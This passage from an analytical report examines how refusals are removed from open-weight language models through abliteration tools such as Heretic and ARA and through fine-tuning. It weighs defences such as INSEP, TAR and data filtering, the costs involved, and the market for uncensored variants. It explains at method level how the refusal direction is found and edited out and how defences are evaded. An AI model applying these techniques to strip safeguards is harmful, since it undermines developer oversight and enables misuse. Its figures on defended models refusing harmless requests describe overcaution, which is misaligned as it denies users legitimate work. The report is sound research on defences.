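Most buyers care less about those 972 requests than about harmless ones that a model refuses by mistake. Young included 350 harmless requests, and refusals of these fell significantly in all 42 of his main edited models except the failed Gemma edit.

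### How much ability the model loses

Across those 42 models, the average score on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and programming changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Most of the losses were small, but the older OLMo model lost 13.2 points on one programming test after ARA.

The cap on distortion did not prevent such losses. Young found no correlation between the first-token measure and the change in ability. One likely reason is that a program can start normally and go wrong on its tenth line. In a separate trial, he corrected one direction-based method for the way Gemma models rescale their activations. The correction cut Gemma-4-31B's refusals by a further 19.9 points, but the model's average ability ended up 21.4 points below the original's, and its score on one programming test 53 points below.

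The 2025 comparison of tools found a similar pattern in older, smaller models. Young tried four tools on 16 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but had ability scores from before and after the edit for only three of the models. Knowledge scores barely moved. Changes in scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, ranged from −18.8 to +1.5 points, and both extremes came from Yi-1.5-9B. That model solved 70.9 percent of the problems before editing and 72.4 percent after an edit with DECCP, a simpler tool that makes a single pass. This gain is within the margin of error. After an edit with Heretic, the model solved 52.1 percent, a loss far outside the margin of error.

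These results don't establish that the simpler tool is better. The main results give the remaining refusals only for Heretic, so DECCP may have preserved Yi's arithmetic ability partly by removing less refusal. After Heretic's edits, eight models refused between 2 and 54 of 100 harmful requests, and the ones that kept the most refusals also tended to be the most distorted. Young tested an earlier version of Heretic, ran each edit once, and counted refusals by keyword, so an answer that called something "illegal" and then explained how to do it could count as a refusal.

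Someone who downloads a finished variant gets whatever edit its uploader made. An informal test compared the original Qwen3.5-27B with Huihui AI's abliterated copy, which had about 216,000 downloads at the time. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the copy scored 83.8 percent and the original 84.4 percent, a difference that might be noise. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that have a popular but wrong answer, the copy scored lower than the original, with 34.5 percent against 40.3 under one scoring method and 51.4 against 58.3 under another.

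Arditi and colleagues also found consistent losses on TruthfulQA, which includes questions such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. The edit may make a model more likely to agree with popular beliefs, or the test may cover topics close to those that models refuse. Huihui AI calls its own method crude, so a more careful edit might have caused a smaller loss.

Even a small loss of ability can outweigh the benefit for a buyer whose requests are rarely refused. The firm in the earlier example sent a model 10,000 requests a month and lost 20 to refusals. If the drop of 0.66 points on MMLU were real and carried over to the firm's work, the edited model would recover those 20 requests but fail on about 66 others. A firm with 500 refusals a month would recover far more requests than it lost.

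### Complying with a request and succeeding at it

In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between complying with a request and succeeding at it. They gave coding models safe Python programs and asked them to add a SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. They wanted the flawed code to train programs that detect such flaws.

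The models were three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, refused every request. The 7-billion model refused 73 percent of the requests built on one collection of programs and 5 percent of those built on another, while the 3-billion model almost never refused. Abliteration cut refusals to zero or nearly zero at all three sizes, and more than 93 percent of the resulting programs were still valid Python. Three automatic detectors then scanned the programs for the flaw, and two of the researchers checked everything the detectors flagged.

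After editing, the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded on 88 to 97 percent of the requests, the 7-billion model on 89 to 90 percent, and the 3-billion model on only 25 to 48 percent. The smallest model had rarely refused even before the edit, and its success was limited by its lack of skill. The largest had been useless for these requests only because it refused them. The value of removing refusals therefore depends on how much ability they were blocking, which tends to be greater in stronger models.

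In *Ablating Safety* (2026), David and Gervais report an edit that raised unsafe compliance much more than skill at a security task. They also tested a cheaper alternative, in which the user tells an unaltered model that the work is authorised. They compared this with altered models on security tasks, general ability and requests outside the intended use. A security company would want to know whether telling the model this works as well as an edit before making one.

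Young's own models also sometimes answered without refusing but gave no harmful help. A second classifier rated as harmful only about three quarters of the answers that WildGuard had not labeled refusals. The rest may have been evasive, incomplete or harmless. This also matters to a buyer, because an evasive answer leaves the task undone, as a refusal does.

### Models with hundreds of billions of parameters

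Most of this evidence comes from models that fit on one graphics processor, but the open models closest to the best closed ones are far larger. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) give the most detailed account of removing refusals from one of these larger models in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*. They work for Cracken AI, a security firm that wanted a model for authorised attacks on computer systems. They edited Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and tried to remove its refusals about cybersecurity while keeping the others.

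To do this, they compared activations on 52 requests for attacks with activations on 73 educational or defensive questions about similar techniques. Choosing the examples took several attempts because their earlier, more generic lists had removed refusals of every kind. They also found that refusal in very large models was spread across many layers, so editing a few middle layers, which had worked on smaller models, was not enough.

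On the firm's own test set, the edited Kimi K2 refused 7 percent of the cybersecurity requests, down from 100 percent. It still refused all requests for explicit content and 75 percent of those about violence. On public test sets, however, refusals of cybercrime requests fell only from 88 to 51 percent. Hadetskyi and colleagues report that the edited model complied less as requests became less like the examples they had used to find the direction. The 51 percent figure is probably the better estimate for a buyer whose requests differ from the firm's examples.

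Hadetskyi and colleagues also ran a standard version of the edit on 24 models and found that size did not predict resistance. Refusals fell by 38.9 points in Qwen3-8B but only 1.4 points in the larger Qwen3-14B, and they did not change in Mistral-Large, which has 123 billion parameters. Hadetskyi and colleagues add that more thorough tools can remove refusals from models like Mistral-Large, but only by removing them on every subject, which may not bother a buyer who just wants fewer refusals. Scores on a sample of MMLU fell by at most 2.8 points, in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

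Outsiders cannot easily check the Kimi K2 result because the firm has not released the edited weights, although it promises to release the code and test data. The firm counted refusals by matching phrases such as "I cannot", without human judges. It is also inconsistent about GLM-4.7, a 355-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which it describes as fully resistant in the text but partly susceptible in its list of models.

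There is other evidence that stripping works at this scale. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that publicly available uncensored versions of Kimi K2 had refusal rates of 0 to 20 percent across all subjects. Uploaders also offer stripped copies of GLM-5.3, a later Zhipu model, but their descriptions are closer to advertisements than measurements. Models of similar design differed so much that a result for Kimi K2 or GLM-4.7 cannot replace a test of the GLM-5.3 copies themselves.

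### For whom removal is cheap

Removal is cheap for the person making the edit, even at this scale. Hadetskyi and colleagues used about 600 processor-hours for all 24 models, at six edit strengths each. At $4 an hour, that comes to $2,400, or an average of $100 per model. Kimi K2 must have cost more than the average, since its file takes up more than 1.1 terabytes and finding the direction means running the whole model on the example requests. Changing the weights afterwards needs little computing power, because a program can open the file piece by piece and rewrite only the matrices it needs to change.

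People who download an already edited model pay nothing for the edit, but what they can do with it depends on its size. Carleo and colleagues ran all three of their edited models on an ordinary laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory and no separate graphics processor. They stored each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks a 14-billion-parameter model to roughly 7 gigabytes. They allowed up to ten minutes per request, so this setup suits users who can wait. The same compression would still leave Kimi K2 at around 500 gigabytes.

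Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for any one token, which saves computation but little memory, because the next token may need different parameters. Hadetskyi and colleagues ran their models on a machine with eight H200 processors. Renting that machine for a month costs about $23,000 at the same assumed price. Running the model for two days would therefore cost more than the edit, even if the edit had cost ten times the average.

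A firm that already runs Kimi K2 on its own machines can ignore this expense, since the edited model needs the same hardware as the original. A firm that buys access from a hosting company shares the cost of the machines with many other customers. Unless some host also serves the edited model, that firm would have to rent a whole machine for itself. The firm that lost 20 requests a month would then pay $23,000 a month to recover $100 worth of work. At $5 per request, it would have to recover about 150 refused requests a day to break even, before counting the hosting fees it would no longer pay.

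## Attempts to make refusals hard to remove

Removing refusals takes few resources for most of today's open-weight models, but developers may learn to train models whose refusals withstand removal attempts. The first premise of the removability argument would then no longer hold. Researchers have tried to make the refusal signal harder to isolate, to make models resist later fine-tuning, and to control what models learn in pretraining.

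### Longer refusals

Many models refuse in a few stock phrases. Llama 2, for example, tends to begin with "I cannot provide". In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that such uniform answers leave a compact signal in the model's activations that is easy to find and remove. They therefore trained models to give extended refusals, which begin with a neutral overview of the topic, then decline the request and explain why. If someone asks how to fake the sender of an email, the model explains what email spoofing is, declines to supply techniques, and describes the harm spoofing does.

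Researchers fine-tuned three models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 4,289 harmful requests paired with extended refusals and 5,711 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. They then abliterated both the retrained models and the originals. After abliteration, the original Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 20.7 percent of harmful test questions, and the retrained version refused 92.7 percent. Both retrained Qwen models stayed above 90 percent, while the originals fell to about 15 percent.

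The retraining lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by at most 1.3 points. Abliterating the retrained Llama model lowered its score further, from 46.4 to 41.8 percent, and made about 11 percent of its answers incoherent. Abu Shairah and colleagues used another language model to sort the answers into safe and unsafe, so some of the incoherent ones may have counted as refusals.

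It is less clear why the method works. Abu Shairah and colleagues think that longer refusals spread the signal over many dimensions, so the edit cannot merge harmful and harmless requests in the model's activations. Their measurements support this only partly. After the edit, the average activations for the two kinds of request were closer together in the retrained Llama model (61 units apart) than in the ordinary one (83 units), yet the retrained model refused far more often.

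### Training a model while its refusals are missing

A developer can also remove the refusal direction during training, give the altered model a harmful request, and adjust the weights until the model refuses anyway. This trains the model to refuse using the signals that remain. Young cites one such method that cut the success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B from 53 to 10 percent, and another that cut attack success by about 95 percent.

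*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) proposes a defense called abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. In a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93 to 49 percent. But the defended model refused 11 percent of harmless requests, while the original refused none.

A later retest was less favourable to these methods. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, retrained six published defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They applied four kinds of weight edit, and also tried starting the model's answer with compliant words. Their overall score for a defended model is

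(1 − H) × Q × K

H is the average harmfulness of the model's answers under the five attacks. Q is the lowest of three measures: the share of answers that are coherent, the share that address the question, and the share of harmless requests the model does not refuse. K is the fraction of the original MMLU score the model keeps. Multiplying by Q prevents a broken model from getting the best score. One defence reduced H to 0.003 on a small Llama model, but that model refused 86 percent of the harmless requests.

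Each of the six defences scored below the undefended model on at least two of the eight. The table gives some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B. ReFAT produced the fall from 53 to 10 percent on Llama-3-8B. AMRA disguises the refusal signal instead of strengthening it.

| Defence | Harm after simple abliteration | Harm after Heretic | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
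| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.86 |

AMRA's low harm is misleading because only about half of that model's answers were coherent. ReFAT made no difference against Heretic, the automated tool Young used.

INSEP is Brugere and colleagues' own defence. It attacks the measurement on which abliteration depends, the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Let m and m′ be the average components of the two groups along the refusal direction, and v and v′ their variances. The training reduces

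d = (m − m′)² / (v + v′)

In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmful requests averaged 2 along r and harmless ones averaged 1. If both variances are 0.1, then d = 1 / 0.2 = 5. If training moves the harmful average to 1.2, d falls to 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2, and the two groups mostly overlap. The training also rewards the model for keeping its original refusals and helpful answers. Refusal then has to depend on something other than r, so removing r has little effect on it.

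INSEP had the best average score on all eight models, but the comparison somewhat favours it. Brugere and colleagues ran the rival defences at their published settings, and a search for better settings raised one defence's score on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.46 to 0.76. The attacks also estimated the refusal direction from requests that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model, and they excluded harmful fine-tuning as a separate threat. Young adds that defences built around estimating a direction may lose value if people switch to edits that do not estimate one, such as ARA.

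Some defences mislead the person editing the model. Young describes one that adds decoy directions, which cut Heretic's success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 88.7 to 18 percent. Another allows refusals to be removed but makes the edited model give false answers to most hazardous requests. A buyer might prefer a refusal, since he would at least know that the task had not been done.

### Training a model to withstand fine-tuning

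Someone who cannot remove refusals by editing the model can still try to remove them through further training. Tamper-resistant training is meant to prevent this. Kuo and colleagues tested two such methods, TAR and SEAM.

In TAR, the developer simulates the attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful answers for a few steps. He measures how likely the copy still is to refuse, then adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will be more likely to keep refusing after the same fine-tuning. In SEAM, he tries to make the attack ruin the model. Fine-tuning follows a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how a small change to each weight would affect the model's errors. SEAM pushes the gradients for harmful and ordinary answers in opposite directions, so that each step towards better harmful answers makes the ordinary ones worse.

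Kuo and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B with and without these defences. Fine-tuning succeeded on 76.6 percent of harmful requests in the undefended model, 73.4 percent with SEAM and 50.4 percent with TAR. Abliteration succeeded on 99, 98 and 83 percent, respectively. It involves no training on harmful answers, so it is unlike the attacks that SEAM and TAR rehearse.

Those last figures overstate how often a single edited model would comply. Kuo and colleagues made up to 96 edited versions and counted a request as a success if any of them complied. In another of their experiments, on the same base model and test set, abliteration succeeded on only 26 percent of requests with TAR, perhaps because the training had differed. A single edit chosen in advance succeeded on 6 percent with TAR and 58 percent with SEAM. TAR may therefore protect against a simple edit, but it made the model much less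 capable, lowering its MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4 percent.

Other tests of tamper resistance have had similar results. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe that developers of these defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best hold for only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and those that hold longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Part of the problem is that each team has tested its defence in its own way. *TamperBench* (2026) attempts to set a common standard by testing 21 open-weight models, some with defences, against nine kinds of tampering.

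### Models that cannot help

These defences all leave the model's knowledge in place and try to stop people from reaching it. A developer can instead keep the knowledge out of the model by filtering the training text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from the training text, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on it from scratch. Their stricter filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a long list, removing about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. For the last stage of training, a milder version used a second program to restore harmless documents that the list had caught. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the model.

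The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests but much worse on questions about the missing subject. Their scores on that subject stayed low through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier defences had withstood. The models did badly because they did not know the answers, not because they were refusing, since O'Brien and colleagues had skipped the training that turns a model into an assistant.

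Abliteration removes a model's refusals but does not add knowledge missing from its training data. If that data was filtered to exclude a subject, an abliterated copy of the model would answer questions about that subject but get them wrong.

But a user can supply the knowledge again. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models used it well. Adding a defence that scrambles the model's processing of dangerous text prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. The 10,000 steps of retraining took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which would cost about $136 at $4 an hour each. O'Brien and colleagues think the training text could be harder to obtain than the computing power, because the collection they used, together with its tests, cost its makers over $200,000. *Preemptive LLM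 Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) studies how to stop a released model from acquiring a chosen ability through later training.

Filtering also covers only some of what models refuse to do. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. Writing the landlord's letter, for example, takes ordinary English, some familiarity with tenancy law and a readiness to mislead, and no developer could filter those out and still have a useful model. Computer security is similarly difficult because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Results vary even for scientific facts, and Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering did not work for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

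### Safety pretraining

Pretraining might still affect how hard a model's refusals are to remove. In safety pretraining, the developer removes unsafe text, rewrites some of it as educational or cautionary material, tags harmful passages, and mixes in conversations with refusals. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) abliterated six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, each made with a different selection of these methods. They gave every version 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after the edit.

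The version with all the ingredients refused most of the harmful requests both before and after the edit, and changed least. The version with only filtered and rewritten text refused the most before the edit but complied with many of the same requests afterwards. Adding either the tags or the refusals made the edit less effective.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is the most fragile choice, but none of the six versions isolates that choice. The closest is the ordinary release of the same model, which did lose most of its resistance. Their edit may also have been weak, since it had no effect on Qwen3, while the standard edit that Hadetskyi and colleagues used worked well on one Qwen3 model. The study is a reason to try safety pretraining on larger models, but it is not yet evidence that safety pretraining would withstand Heretic.

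### The current state of the defences

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, judged that technical safeguards for open-weight models "remain immature". They noted that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse attempts to make a model unlearn harmful material, and that filtering appears more robust. A few months later, Casper and colleagues went further, arguing that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can only make the process more laborious.

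INSEP is newer than either assessment and resists weight edits better than the defences they covered, but it does not address fine-tuning. Young's comparison of releases also found that newer models were not uniformly more resistant. The first premise therefore still holds for refusals in general, but it fails for knowledge that a developer has filtered out, because removing a model's refusals does not restore that knowledge.

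A defence has to stop even the most capable and determined uploader, because people share edited models. If a defence raises the cost of an edit from $5 to $5,000, hardly any individual buyer will pay for one, but a single uploader who does can supply everybody else. Filtering has the same weakness, since someone who restores the missing knowledge by training can publish the result.

### If refusals became durable

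If a defence did hold, a security company that now downloads an open model and strips its refusals could no longer do so, and the model would refuse dozens of the company's requests a day. The competitive penalty that the company had avoided by removing refusals would return, and the open developer, like a closed one, would have to consider how many buyers it would lose because of them.

The defence might itself make a model less competitive by causing it to refuse more harmless requests. The firm in the earlier example loses only 20 of its 10,000 monthly requests to refusals, which costs it $100. If it switched to a model that refused 11 percent of harmless requests, as the small Gemma model did after ART, it would lose about 1,100 requests and $5,500 a month. This would drive away even buyers who had never thought of removing refusals. Casper and colleagues ask for methods that keep safer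 models competitive, and Bengio and colleagues warn that limiting a model's abilities can hinder commercial objectives. These drawbacks may be much smaller with INSEP, which left Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score unchanged and raised its refusals of harmless test requests from 5.1 to 6.4 percent.

Some buyers might pay for refusals that survive fine-tuning. A bank that fine-tunes an open model on its own documents can weaken the refusals by accident, as Qi and colleagues found with everyday instruction data. But the bank only needs protection against its own mistakes, not against people who remove refusals on purpose, and the developer would lose those people as customers if it blocked them.

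Those customers would go to rivals who release models without such defences. If two equally capable open models refused the same requests but only one had durable refusals, the security company would choose the other, strip its refusals and carry on as before. Open developers would then be competing over how easily buyers can remove refusals, even if none of them trained a model to refuse less. The company would run out of alternatives only if every developer with a comparably good open model adopted the defence, and any developer that held back would gain customers from all the others. Christiano describes this situation, in which no developer can bear the losses from adopting a safety measure alone. Regulators could require the defence, but the requirement would have to cover developers in both the United States and China, and it would not affect the undefended models people have already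 downloaded.

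## Who makes and who uses uncensored variants

The removability argument assumes that refusals will stay easy to remove and that people who want a model without them get one. Most of the evidence on the second assumption comes from Hugging Face, the main website where developers and hobbyists publish model weights, and GitHub, where programmers publish code. Researchers can count uploads to these sites, but they can't see what people do with the files on their own computers.

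### The makers

The most recent large count comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by 10a Labs, a security company. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific uploaders had published. It then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results, 30 percent of which were rejected as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's sorting against human judgement, so the error rate is unknown.

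At least 1,055 accounts made the originals. Of these accounts, 61 percent published a single model, but 22 accounts produced 31 percent of the total. Huihui AI, which made the abliterated Qwen3.5-27B discussed earlier, published 192. Another account used Heretic, the automated tool that Young tested, to remove refusals from models in 72 families in 79 days.

Production rose sharply after Heretic appeared in November 2025. Makers published about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of makers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055.

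Heretic probably does not explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54 percent of new originals in early 2026, which would leave about 155 a month made by other means, well above the old average. Some of those may be unlabelled Heretic models, since 21 percent of all the originals carry no sign of how they were made. The old average also does not show any growth within the 22 months it covers.

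Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, gives a political reason for his work. In *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 NPR story published by WXXI News, he objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

### Why copies outlast the original

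Several people often modify or repackage an uncensored variant before it reaches its users. Suppose someone strips the refusals from a model with 8 billion parameters and uploads the 16-gigabyte result to Hugging Face. A second person downloads it, compresses each weight to about 4 bits, and uploads a 4-gigabyte version that runs on an ordinary laptop. A third adds the smaller version to the library of Ollama, a program that can download and start a model with a single command. If Hugging Face deletes the first upload, the later versions still work, because each is a complete model.

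10a Labs found that the people who remove refusals from models are mostly not the people who compress them. Only 24 percent of the makers also published compressed copies. Three accounts produced 52 percent of the compressed copies, and the largest, mradermacher, produced 36 percent. It takes requests from the public for models to compress. The owner of the third-largest account describes himself as part of mradermacher's team, so the work may be even more concentrated.

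Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average, but the copies are spread very unevenly. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of Huihui AI's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. The remaining originals average about two each, and many probably have none. Deleting an original may therefore remove an obscure model from public view, but it does little to remove a popular one, because copies remain.

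Triangle104, the account with the second-most copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs writes that the account's 936 copies persist elsewhere, but does not report how many it found. In an earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a third of the uncensored models they had identified on Hugging Face had reached five other platforms.

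If the other two thirds existed only on Hugging Face, a purge there would make many variants hard to find, although people who had downloaded them could upload them again. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep Heretic available in case such sites take abliterated models down.

### Why the counts differ

Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 uncensored models in July 2025, more than three times the number of originals that 10a Labs found eight months later. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted 8,608 repositories in September 2025. A repository is a folder on the site that usually holds one model.

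| Study | Data up to | What it counted | Total | Compressed copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 | 8,647, included in the total |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories whose names, tags or descriptions suggest removal | 8,608 | Included in the total |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals whose refusals someone removed on purpose | 3,471 | 8,164, counted separately |

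Compressed copies account for much of the difference. Without them, Lin and colleagues' total falls to 2,951, close to 10a Labs' number of originals.

Some of this agreement is luck, because the two studies define an uncensored model differently. Lin and colleagues count any model that lacks safeguards, even if its developer never added them. They collected 17,104 models, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored" and "lewd", and mapped the models and training data each was derived from. They then trained a neural network on 2,436 models they had labelled, half of them uncensored, to label the rest.

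This method can find a variant whose description doesn't mention refusals, but it also picks up official models that nobody has altered. The most downloaded model on Lin and colleagues' list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which the French company Mistral released as a pretrained model, before any training to refuse. Lin and colleagues cite its downloads as evidence that people use uncensored models widely, but they are not evidence that people remove refusals or seek out copies without them.

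Sokhansanj relied on keywords, including "roleplay" and "unlock". A model for writing interactive stories could match those terms and still refuse as often as its original. He also kept ambiguous cases and did not separate originals from copies. Data collection for both 2025 studies ended before Heretic existed, so neither includes the surge that 10a Labs recorded.

### How much the variants refuse

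Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the variants and to five official models. The variants complied fully or partly with 80.0 percent of the requests on average, and the official models with 19.2 percent. GPT-5 rated the answers, and on a sample of 300 its ratings matched Sokhansanj's own in almost every case.

Most of the 20 variants do not derive from any of the five official models, so these averages don't show how much removing refusals changed a particular model. Compliance also varied a good deal among the official models. One, a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, complied with 39 percent of the requests without any editing to remove refusals.

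Lin and colleagues compared uncensored variants with the original models. In a random sample of 12 abliterated models, 68.0 percent of answers to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase, compared with 12.5 percent for their originals. For 12 fine-tuned variants, the figure was 77.6 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for their originals.

Both studies suggest that a typical variant still fails to comply with between a fifth and a third of harmful requests, so people looking for a model that never refuses often get one that only refuses less. Young's best edits of newer models left fewer refusals, though on different requests.

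### What people build with them

10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. Of these, 37 percent were general chatbots, 16 percent were security tools, and 16 percent were programs for processing documents. 10a Labs classed 411 applications (25 percent) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous, meaning people could use them for legitimate or harmful purposes.

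This classification has no category for harmless applications. Its broad malicious category includes applications designed for hacking or for content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which might cover a tool for authorised security tests or a program for writing erotica. Lin and colleagues examined 229 GitHub applications by hand and considered most benign. They classed 14, or about 6 percent, as malicious, all for explicit role-play or storytelling. Much of the gap between 6 and 25 percent is probably due to these definitions.

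Few of the applications seem to be popular. GitHub users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval, and the 1,643 applications have about 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven each.

Many people seem to want uncensored models for sexual content. In Lin and colleagues' collection, the descriptions of 3,446 models mentioned explicit role-play, while those of 413 mentioned offensive cybersecurity. Lin and colleagues also identified 52 web services that ran on uncensored models, of which 37 offered explicit role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code.

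Users of these services may still use closed models. Nearly three quarters of the 52 services also offered closed models or open ones with their refusals intact. One of them, Muah.AI, had over 14,000 active users, and Lin and colleagues found 183 accounts that reported paying for it. Its basic subscription cost $19.99 a month, and more expensive ones, at up to $99.99, added more powerful models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

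Evidence about people who run a variant on their own computers is only anecdotal, because nobody else sees their requests. NPR mentions several X users who said they had made pornography with abliterated models. It also reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. These stories are a reason to worry about misuse, but they are weak evidence of what the typical user does.

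### Companies that sell access

A company that cannot justify renting a whole machine for a model as large as Kimi K2 needs a host that serves the edited version to many customers at once. Such hosts were rare in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many hosts.

Venice is the most developed commercial service that 10a Labs found. It sells access to 144 models, including closed ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several that it advertises as uncensored. For one of the uncensored models, Venice commissioned the creator of Dolphin, a popular family of uncensored models, to remove refusals from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Venice reports that the resulting model refuses 2.2 percent of requests.

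Venice charges 20 cents per million input tokens for one of its uncensored models and 50 cents for another, meant for role-play. Community uploaders have published 73 repackaged copies of the model Venice commissioned, so a customer with a suitable computer can run that one without paying Venice.

Abliteration.ai, a startup in Palo Alto, offers a much more capable model, an edited version of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 that it launched in September 2026. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, the company advertises the model for offensive security work, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and testing AI agents. The company claims that the edit leaves the model's reasoning and coding ability unchanged, though edits have sometimes reduced these abilities in other models.

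The company also tries to make switching easy. Its sales page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, advertises an interface that works with most software written for OpenAI's. The company charges by use instead of a monthly fee and says it keeps no record of what customers send or receive. In October 2026 it launched a cheaper version (Wright, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, 2026). Website owners were rushing that week to fix newly disclosed flaws in the programming language PHP, and Wright's headline described the timing as "the Worst Possible Time."

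Abliteration.ai still imposes some limits. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't generate text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that customers can set their own restrictions. It also reports that the company is working on preventing violence but has not introduced robust identity checks.

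Its co-founder, Devon, argues that defenders need to imitate attackers to "move as fast as possible". This is a reasonable case for selling to security teams, but without robust identity checks the company can't be sure that its customers are defenders. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is alarmed that American companies can sell dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

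Abliteration.ai's customers are still subject to the company's rules, because it controls the servers, as the developer of a closed model does. But customers can choose most of the restrictions, which would suit the bank in the earlier example if it wants to decide what its chatbot refuses.

Other companies use the word "uncensored" more narrowly. Multiverse Computing (2026) sells versions of GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B without the restrictions that it says steer answers about sensitive political topics towards a state-approved narrative. It recommends these versions for journalism and policy research. A newspaper might want such a model without wanting one that helps people attack computer networks.

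### How many users choose a variant

Thousands of variants exist, but they could have millions of users or hardly any. A useful measure would compare their use with that of the official models they derive from. Sokhansanj comes closest to this comparison. He recorded 43.1 million downloads for all the variants in his collection combined, and 38.4 million for one official model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

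Variants of every family together had therefore attracted only slightly more downloads than a single original. Lin and colleagues list another 22.6 million downloads for two of Mistral's official chat models. The variants account for about 41 percent of the combined downloads of the variants and these three official models. Their share of all downloads must be much lower, because this total leaves out every other official model, including Meta's Llama models, from which about half of the variants in Sokhansanj's collection derive.

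Nobody can turn that ceiling into an estimate of users, because Hugging Face does not publish downloads per person. Someone who downloads a variant to a newly rented cloud machine every day adds 30 downloads a month, while someone who downloads it once and uses it daily for a year adds one. The count also includes downloads by researchers, automated programs and people who try a variant once out of curiosity.

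Some of these errors overstate the variants' share of use. A company that hosts an official Llama model may download it once and then serve thousands of customers, whose use never appears in the figures. Since few hosts offered uncensored models in 2025, this probably makes the variants' share of downloads larger than their share of use. Automated tests that repeatedly download a popular official model would have the opposite effect. Sokhansanj also had no download figures for 9.7 percent of the repositories.

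The figures are also a poor guide to which variants people prefer, because the repository labels probably miss many compressed files. Repositories labeled as compressed received only 10.1 percent of the downloads, but mradermacher, the largest maker of compressed copies in 10a Labs' data, received 21.5 percent of all the downloads that Sokhansanj tracked. The 10.1 percent figure therefore doesn't show that people rarely use the small versions that 10a Labs considers essential.

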